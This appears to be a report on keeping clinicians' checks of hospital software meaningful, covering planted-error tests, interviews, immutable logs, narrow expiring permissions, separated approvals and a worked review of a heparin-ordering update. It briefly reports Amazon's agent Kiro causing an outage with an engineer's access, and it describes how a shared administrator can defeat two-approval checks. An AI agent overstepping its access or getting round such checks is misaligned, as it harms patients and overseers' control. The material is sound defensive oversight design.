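Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

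Researchers compared airport screeners' scores for finding planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests. But screeners overall found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images, so an airport can't assume that a screener who scores 90% would catch 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners or following them over time.

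Such comparisons take many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about one person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If a pharmacy needed similar numbers and planted three errors a day among a pharmacist's 300 orders, it would take about seven weeks to plant 100 errors and 14 weeks to plant 214.

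Scores also rose over the four years, and the best screeners became hard to tell apart. The screeners may have improved, or come to recognise the pictures. Some pictures look artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six, and estimated that without badly aligned items, the miss rate at the airport studied would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

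Planted images can also show how workload affects detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. A hospital could plant errors in the same way to see whether its pharmacists miss more of them when the queue is longer.

The airport evidence has two gaps. The system recorded hits but not false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. A hospital should therefore plant correct cases as well as wrong ones. The X-ray machines also had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners had no software verdict to follow. The results show that planted tests can measure attention, but they provide little evidence about automation bias.

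### Where to plant the errors

Suppose 9,000 of a pharmacy's orders are routine and 1,000 are difficult, and the software makes 50 errors in each group. A pharmacist misses 10% of the errors in routine orders and 60% of those in difficult ones, so she misses 5 + 30 = 35 of the 100. If the hospital tests her by planting errors evenly across all orders, 90% of them will fall in routine orders and she will miss only 15% of the planted errors, far below her actual miss rate of 35%.

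Ghanem proposes detecting this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the software's own errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer and the software fail independently. Here the ratio is 35/15, or about 2.3. He developed this measure for AI models that write and check code, not for pharmacists, but the problem it measures is likely to arise wherever the same cases are hard for both software and people.

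### Planted mammograms

The closest clinical equivalent comes from a breast-screening service in Boston. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

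Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in screening, where it made up about 1% of cases during the study, compared with half in the laboratory. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain all of the difference. Either way, a hospital that tests reviewers only in special sessions with many errors will probably overestimate how well they check on an ordinary day. However, the study measured how well radiologists found cancers, not how they responded to wrong advice.

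Planting errors in live care has risks that an airport doesn't face. A false order might reach a real patient, or another program might act on the false record, for example by reserving a bed. The Boston researchers reduced these risks by using invented identities and keeping the cases out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the system identified it as a test. The radiologists had consented in advance, and none reported recognising a planted case. Radiologists also normally read these mammograms hours or days after the examination, so a planted case was unlikely to delay urgent treatment.

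Staff who know about planted errors may also dismiss a real one as a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake at airports, where a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted image assumes it is safe. A hospital can avoid some of these dangers by using simulation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six out of eight planted medication errors and hazards but performed only one of the seven steps in a double-check. Simulation is safer for patients, but staff may be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested. It makes sense to start with simulation and plant errors in live work only where a block reliably stops them before they affect anyone's care.

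### Working rules that logs miss

Planted cases can show that a check has weakened but not why. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial tasks or theory and misses much of what people do at work. Interviews and observation can capture some of what this research misses.

Morgan and colleagues apply Elinor Ostrom's seven types of "rules in use" to the supervision of doctors. The questions below adapt those types to a pharmacy.

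| Type of rule | What it governs | A question for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Roles and the actions attached to them | Who is expected to stop a wrong order? |
| Boundary | Who can enter or leave a role | Who covers for you, and what training do they have? |
| Aggregation | How several views become one decision | Whose answer stands if you and the software disagree? |
| Information | What people know when they act | What can't you see when you approve an order? |
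| Payoff | Rewards and penalties | What happens if you hold up the queue? |
| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | Which treatments does the software never suggest? |
| Choice | What a person may do in a given situation | What do you do at 3 a.m. if the system is slow? |

Interview answers can explain figures that look reassuring. If a pharmacist says that managers question her whenever the queue exceeds 20 orders, her high rate of agreement with the software may reflect that pressure. If a nurse says that everyone scans the label on the cart, a perfect scanning record is little evidence that the intended check took place. The interviewer should then compare these answers with the written policy and find out whether anyone with the authority to approve the practice has done so.

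Morgan and colleagues also emphasise that doctors supervise one another as a team. When a consultant questions a junior doctor about her reasoning, they may discover a mistake without anyone overriding the software. Juniors may hesitate to challenge their seniors, so interviewers should talk to them separately. The framework is based on documents and earlier research, and Morgan and colleagues say it needs testing in practice.

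Interviews can miss a change because people may not notice when software influences them, and they may hide a shortcut from an interviewer they think reports to their manager. Observers can see the shortcut directly, but staff may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching. A hospital can be more confident when the logs, the interviews and the planted cases give the same result.

### Who should hold the data

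The vendor usually has the most detailed records, but it gains if customers believe its software needs less supervision. In the study of software-written notes, the vendor's figure for how much text physicians kept was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so a hospital that relied on it would know nothing about edits to the other 87%. Contracts should therefore give the hospital the raw logs, including the software's original output, so that it can calculate its own figures.

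Managers may benefit from the shift too. A manager who has cut pharmacists' posts because the software works well has little reason to look for evidence that the remaining staff can't check it. She could also make their checking look effective by choosing easy test cases. Someone outside her budget and the vendor's control, such as the hospital's patient safety department or an outside auditor, should choose the cases and analyse the results. Xie and colleagues count formal nursing representation as part of a hospital's capacity to govern its digital systems, and the same argument supports giving pharmacists and physicians a say in how the hospital interprets their figures.

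Individual scores need more protection than departmental ones. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their planted-image results, which is hard to justify when a score is based on too few images. A pharmacist who expects punishment may reject borderline orders to protect her score, delaying treatment for real patients. But a hospital can't ignore a reviewer who repeatedly misses dangerous errors. It could give each person her own results, show managers only departmental totals, and let the safety department examine an individual's score once it covers enough cases to be fair.

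## Which controls keep a boundary enforceable?

A hospital can plant errors to find out whether its pharmacists have stopped checking, but if they have, some patients have already gone without the check. Other controls block an unapproved change before it takes effect, or make it lapse after a set time. The evidence for most of these other controls comes from accidents where they were missing, not from trials.

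### Limits outside the software

Suppose a program drafts heparin orders. The hospital could write "never submit an order" into the program's instructions, or it could set the electronic record to reject any order from the program's account that lacks a physician's signature. The second limit holds even if the program has a bug or misinterprets its instructions.

US rules for controlled substances such as opioids already take this approach. *Electronic prescription application requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars software from transmitting a prescription until the prescriber has signed it with two-factor authentication, such as a password and a physical token. If anyone changes the drug or dose after she has marked the prescription as ready, she must review it again. She can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each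 one as ready with its details on the screen. A similar rule would have prevented Cigna's doctors from signing refusals in batches, though it could not have ensured that they read what was on their screens.

Some of the best evidence for outside limits comes from the Therac-20, whose interlocks kept a software error from injuring anyone. An outside limit requires maintaining a second system, which will sometimes reject a correct order at a bad moment. The limit can also fail if it relies on the program it is meant to restrain. For example, if the record checks a heparin dose against a body weight supplied by the drafting program, the check will miss an error in the weight.

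Instructions to an AI agent have another weakness. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that when staff write rules into these instructions, such as when to escalate a patient's message, the rules can end up with no owner, version history or tests. They call this burden "rule debt". Their theory is untested, but a hospital could easily lose track of rules that 30 departments each wrote into their own agents.

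### Narrow permissions that expire

US chemical plants must issue a permit before anyone welds on or near a process that contains highly hazardous chemicals. The permit lists the object to be welded and the dates when the work is allowed. A hospital could limit software's permission in the same way, for instance by allowing it to draft heparin rate changes for adults on three named wards until 31 March.

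Narrow limits and expiry dates on access prevent different failures. Amazon's agent Kiro caused the outage using an engineer's current access, so an expiry date probably wouldn't have helped, but a separate account with narrower access might have. An expiry date is more useful for access that someone granted for a pilot and then forgot.

Some events should end a permission early. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, a hospital must withdraw a prescriber's permission to sign controlled-substance prescriptions on the day it discovers that her token is missing, her registration has expired or she has left. Similarly, a new version or a change of vendor could end a software system's permission.

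Narrow permissions take work to define and renew, so staff may ask for broad ones. A permission that lapses at 2 a.m. could also harm patients. Permissions should therefore expire on a weekday morning and return the software to its previous, smaller role instead of switching it off. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend predefined limits on what agents may do, with a clinician's approval for high-impact actions, but they don't report testing whether this works.

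### Two approvals and one administrator

Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one person can supply both. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for finding such weaknesses. The analyst lists every way an action could happen, including through updates, password resets and maintenance tools, and works out who would have to take part in each. People or programs count as one party, called a "trust domain", if they share an administrator, keys, updates or organisational control.

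In one of their cases, a company releases a payment when two of three approvers agree. Call the approvers A, B and C. If each controls her own login and a separate party, R, must release the money, the smallest groups that can make the payment are

{A, B, R}, {A, C, R} and {B, C, R}

Now suppose that there is no separate release and one administrator, I, can recover all three logins. The smallest group is then

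{I}

If a rule requires two approvals for a payment, an administrator who can reset two users' logins can give both approvals alone, and the payment record will still show two names.

As a hypothetical example, if each approver's login has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.03%. If the thief needs only the administrator's login, which also has a 1% chance of being stolen, the risk is more than 30 times as high. A third or fourth approver wouldn't reduce it, because the thief could use the administrator's login to recover those logins too.

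Wu and colleagues also ask whether someone could defeat a check without taking over the checker's login. Applied to a pharmacist's review of heparin orders, their four tests might find these problems:

- A vendor could alter the check with an update that changes which orders need review.
- The drafting program could satisfy the check by itself if an automatic dose test used only data from that program.
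- A manager could disable the check by switching on auto-verification.
- A nurse could avoid the check by using the cabinet's override.

The method has not been peer reviewed, and it was developed by employees of Havenlon, a security company. Its payment case is a constructed example, and any such analysis will miss a route that the analyst forgets to list. Still, the method revealed a weakness in one of Havenlon's own designs. Five parties normally had to contribute to a digital signature, but one of them could replace the certificates of two others, which left only three independent parties.

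The controlled-substance rules offer a hospital precedent for separating approvals. Two people approve the list of prescribers who may sign. In a separate unit, one person then enters the permissions and another activates them. This takes more staff time than having one administrator act alone, and a small hospital may struggle to find enough independent people. The arrangement also fails if everyone involved reports to a manager who has already told them to approve.

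### Logs that the software's owner can't edit

A useful log records what the software proposed, which version produced the proposal, what the professional did and who changed any permissions. Controlled-substance software must record the time, type and outcome of each event and the person responsible, and must prevent anyone from modifying the records. An agent also needs its own account, or the log will attribute the agent's actions to the pharmacist whose account it uses.

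The people who operate the software shouldn't be able to decide which records are kept. Wu and colleagues treat control over records as a separate kind of authority, because someone who can both carry out an action and suppress every contrary record controls the official account of it.

A log has little value if nobody reads it. The controlled-substance software must send each prescriber a list of her prescriptions within seven days of the end of the month. A prescriber who finds one she didn't sign has one business day to report it, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Requirements for Electronic Orders and Prescriptions*. A similar monthly list could show physicians which orders the hospital's software had submitted in their names. Some physicians would delete the list unread, even though reading it would take only a few minutes.

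### A tested way back to manual work

In practice, people can overrule software only if they can manage without it. US chemical plants must have written emergency shutdown procedures that specify when a shutdown is required and assign it to qualified operators. A hospital's equivalent would name the people on each shift who can stop the software and those who take over its work.

Staffing is usually the expensive part. In the earlier example of a pharmacy with 600 orders a day and only two pharmacists left, a software failure would leave 360 orders unreviewed on the first day and 720 by the end of the second. The hospital could keep more pharmacists, arrange to borrow them at short notice, or decide in advance to review orders for blood thinners and children's doses first.

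The plan also needs testing during a busy shift. A drill on a quiet Sunday may show that staff can find the paper forms, but not whether they can keep up. Liu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, that the value of automated scheduling depends partly on whether people can check and recover a schedule before its deadline. The same condition seems reasonable for a drug due in 20 minutes.

### Management of change in chemical plants

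The main US rule for plants with highly hazardous chemicals is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 29 CFR 1910.119). It requires a written "management of change" procedure for assessing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before they take effect. For each change, the employer must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects before the process starts up.

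If Bayer had asked for the technical basis for bypassing the interlock before operators began doing it at every start-up, someone would probably have found the weak heater. But the rule dates from 1992, and operators were still bypassing the interlock in 2008. A plant can have a good procedure and still fail to apply it to a long-standing practice. The text of the rule also doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented.

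The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Otherwise, plants would have to review every new valve. A hospital needs a narrower exemption, because whoever gave amiodarone a new code number probably saw the change as a replacement in kind. Besides asking whether an update adds a feature, a pharmacist could ask whether it changes who may propose, approve, carry out or stop a decision, or which cases reach a person. Either change would lead to a full review.

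Staffing cuts also need attention. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that a large cut to a maintenance budget can trigger OSHA's management-of-change procedure if it changes how often the plant tests its equipment. Changes to administrative staff with no role in operations or maintenance don't trigger it. By the same logic, a hospital should treat cutting its pharmacy team from five people to two as a change to the authority boundary.

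### Registers of bypasses

IEC 61511 is an international standard for safety instrumented systems, which use sensors and automatic devices to bring an industrial process to a safe state. The standard allows bypasses but treats them as temporary. According to an extract quoted by Schneider Electric, which sells such systems, a process may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, also lists advance approval, tracking of active bypasses and audits.

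A hospital register could record each bypass with its reason, owner, substitute protection and expiry date. For example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bypass | Nurses may take routine drugs from the cabinet before pharmacist review |
| Reason | The new record system delays verification |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Substitute protection | A second nurse reads the label, and paralysing drugs stay locked |
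| Expiry | After seven days, or on the day of the repair if that is sooner |

An entry like this at Vanderbilt might have settled whether nurses were still allowed to use overrides when Charlene Murphey died. It could also have protected patients, provided the second nurse was available and read the label.

The register should cover standing permissions like this one, not each emergency, because a nurse whose patient has stopped breathing can't fill in a form first, and the cabinet already records what she takes. Renewals need a limit too. If the owner has extended a seven-day bypass ten times, the hospital has in effect changed its procedure and should review that change openly. The register also can't include a copied barcode that nobody has reported.

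### How much credit to give a human check

Process engineers also limit how much risk reduction they attribute to an operator responding to an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity safety function if together they reduce risk by a factor of up to ten. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm and operator fall under the much stricter requirements for safety instrumented systems.

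A hospital could apply the same idea to its reviewers. If a reviewer stops a share *c* of the errors, she reduces the risk by a factor of

1 / (1 − c)

A reviewer has to catch 90% of the software's errors to reduce the number that get through by a factor of ten. In the Dratsch experiment, the very experienced radiologists achieved a factor of about 1.8 and the inexperienced ones 1.2. Radiologists may do better in daily practice, but a hospital that assumes its reviewers catch nearly every error should have to show evidence that they do.

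Hospitals can't copy the rest of the industrial model so directly. A plant usually has a safe state, such as a cold reactor with its valves closed. In a hospital, what is safe depends on the patient, since stopping heparin can cause a clot and continuing it can cause a bleed. Plants also control most of their equipment, while vendors may update hospital software on their own schedule. A hospital would need a contract that gives it notice of each update and the right to refuse or postpone it.

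### Renewing the software's authority

Chemical plants must revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years and certify every year that their operating procedures are current. Five years is too long for software that changes every few months. A hospital might renew the software's authority annually and after any major update, using its data on the software's errors and how many of them reviewers catch.

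Software should return to its previous role if nobody renews its authority. Managers who want to keep that authority in place then have to produce the evidence, whereas usually someone who doubts the software has to prove that it is unsafe. Renewal takes staff time and can become a formality, especially if the hospital has already cut the posts it would need to work without the software. Applying this rule to software authority is a proposal that no trial has tested.

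### Time, practice and the right to refuse

Protected time for review means limiting how many cases a professional has to decide in an hour. At four minutes per order, a pharmacist's limit would be 15. When the queue grows beyond that, the hospital has to call in a colleague or let less urgent orders wait. The argument for a limit relies on arithmetic and on examples like Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, not on a trial. Managers can undermine the limit by giving the pharmacist other work during the same hour.

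US chemical plants must give operators refresher training on operating procedures at least every three years, but an operator can know a procedure without having recently done the work by hand. Practice without the software may preserve manual skill, but it takes staff time, and the colonoscopy studies don't establish how much practice is needed.

Staff who refuse to follow the software need a reliable way to get a physician to review their objection. Adam Hart's refusal to give the fluids succeeded because a physician happened to overhear him. A hospital could require any refusal on safety grounds to go straight to a second physician, and bar managers from counting it against the nurse. Some refusals will be wrong and delay treatment, so the second physician has to answer quickly. A written protection can still fail if colleagues punish the nurse informally, for instance with worse shifts.

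Reporting works better when it also protects the person who reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a prescriber who doesn't report a lost token within one business day may be responsible for prescriptions that someone else writes with it. The process safety rule also requires investigations of incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophe, so problems can get attention before a worker is injured.

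### Letting the software submit a heparin order

Suppose a hospital's software reads each clotting test and drafts a new heparin rate, which a physician signs. The vendor offers an update that would let the software submit the order itself. The pharmacist would still verify the order, and the nurse would still adjust the pump.

| Decision right | Now | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new rate | Software | Software |
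| Approve the order | Physician | Software within set limits, otherwise the physician |
| Veto the order | Pharmacist | Pharmacist |
| Carry out the change | Nurse | Nurse |
| Set the dose limits | Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders | The same leaders |
| Stop the software submitting orders | Not applicable | Any physician, pharmacist or charge nurse |

Only the physician's right to approve orders in advance moves to the software, but that right is important. Her part in ordering goes from level 5 to about level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, so she learns of an order only after it is placed.

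US hospitals already have rules for orders that follow a protocol. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows electronic standing orders only if the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them. The orders must also be consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines and be reviewed regularly. Each order needs specific criteria for its use. The law firm Horty Springer (2019) quotes CMS as forbidding hospitals to use standing orders in a way that requires unauthorised staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. If the software's criteria left a nurse to judge whether heparin was suitable, the protocol would probably break that rule.

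The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required an authorised practitioner to sign drug orders, except those for flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which staff could give under a physician-approved policy after checking for contraindications. Heparin is much more dangerous than a flu vaccine. The hospital's lawyers would have to decide whether software could start a heparin order under a protocol, and whether the update turned the product into a different medical device.

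If the law allows the update, the review could proceed as follows:

1. A pharmacist who doesn't report to the project's sponsor screens the update and sends it for full review because it moves a right to approve.
2. The software prepares complete orders without submitting them, while physicians continue to sign. In a random sample, physicians choose the rate before seeing the software's answer.
3. The patient safety department compares the results and tests how many planted errors the pharmacists catch.
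4. Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders each approve or refuse the update, and record their reasons. The vendor has no vote.
5. One person enters the new permission and another activates it. The electronic record rejects any order outside the limits.
6. Staff on one ward receive training before the software submits its first order there.

The test in step 2 needn't take long. If the software prepares 80 orders a day, it will produce 3,000 in about five and a half weeks. If reviewers check all of them and find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.1%. The sample should include enough patients with kidney disease or recent surgery to estimate the error rate for each group separately.

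The leaders also need to know what the physician's signature contributes. Suppose the software gets 1% of 10,000 drafts wrong, physicians stop half of the errors, and pharmacists stop 80% of the rest. Of the 100 errors, 50 reach the pharmacists and ten reach a nurse. Without the physicians, all 100 would reach the pharmacists and 20 would reach a nurse. To avoid an increase, the software's error rate would have to fall to 0.5%, or the pharmacists would have to catch 90%. (The increase could be smaller if physicians mostly catch errors that pharmacists would easily notice too.)

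The leaders should weigh this against how long patients now wait for a signature. If physicians usually sign within five minutes, the update offers little. If they take two hours, some patients spend that time on the wrong rate, and removing the signature might prevent more harm than it causes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a better model doesn't by itself justify giving scheduling software more authority to release decisions, and the same applies here.

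The permission might last 90 days. It would end sooner if a serious wrong order reached a patient, the vendor released a new version, the pharmacy fell below its agreed staffing, or pharmacists caught fewer than 80% of planted errors. The last condition will sometimes stop the software by chance. If pharmacists really catch 85% of errors, they would still score below 80% about 12% of the time on a test with 50 planted errors. The hospital could plant more errors, or accept that it will occasionally return to signatures unnecessarily.

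Any physician, pharmacist or charge nurse could stop the software from submitting orders, but restarting it would take all three leaders. This would make unnecessary stops more likely, and after one, physicians would go back to signing heparin orders.

### Paperwork and workarounds

These controls can take time away from patients. The nearly hard stop in the Strom trial delayed treatment for four patients. Staff are also more likely to work around a control that doesn't fit their work, and departments may start using unapproved software if a hospital's approval process is slow.

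Most of these controls apply to changes in the rules, not to each order. Reviewing ten proposed changes a year at 40 hours each would take 400 hours, while adding one minute to each of 600 daily orders would take 3,650 hours a year. Committees and IT staff also do most of the work, rather than a nurse with a patient in pain, so fewer people at the bedside have a reason to evade the controls. Caseload caps and practice without the software are exceptions because they take clinical time every week.

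British practice suggests matching the effort to the risk. According to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, IEC 61511 doesn't apply to functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, although the employer still has to maintain them. A hospital could reserve full review for changes that remove a person's approval or veto where an error could cause lasting harm and later checks would probably miss it. The heparin update would need full review, but a program that starts sending appointment reminders without a clerk's approval usually wouldn't, since a patient can phone about a wrong date.

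Small changes still need the two screening questions, which might take ten minutes per update, or the next amiodarone code will be missed. Each control should also have an owner and an expiry date. If a form has not changed a decision in two years, the hospital should find out whether it deters bad proposals, and drop it if it doesn't.
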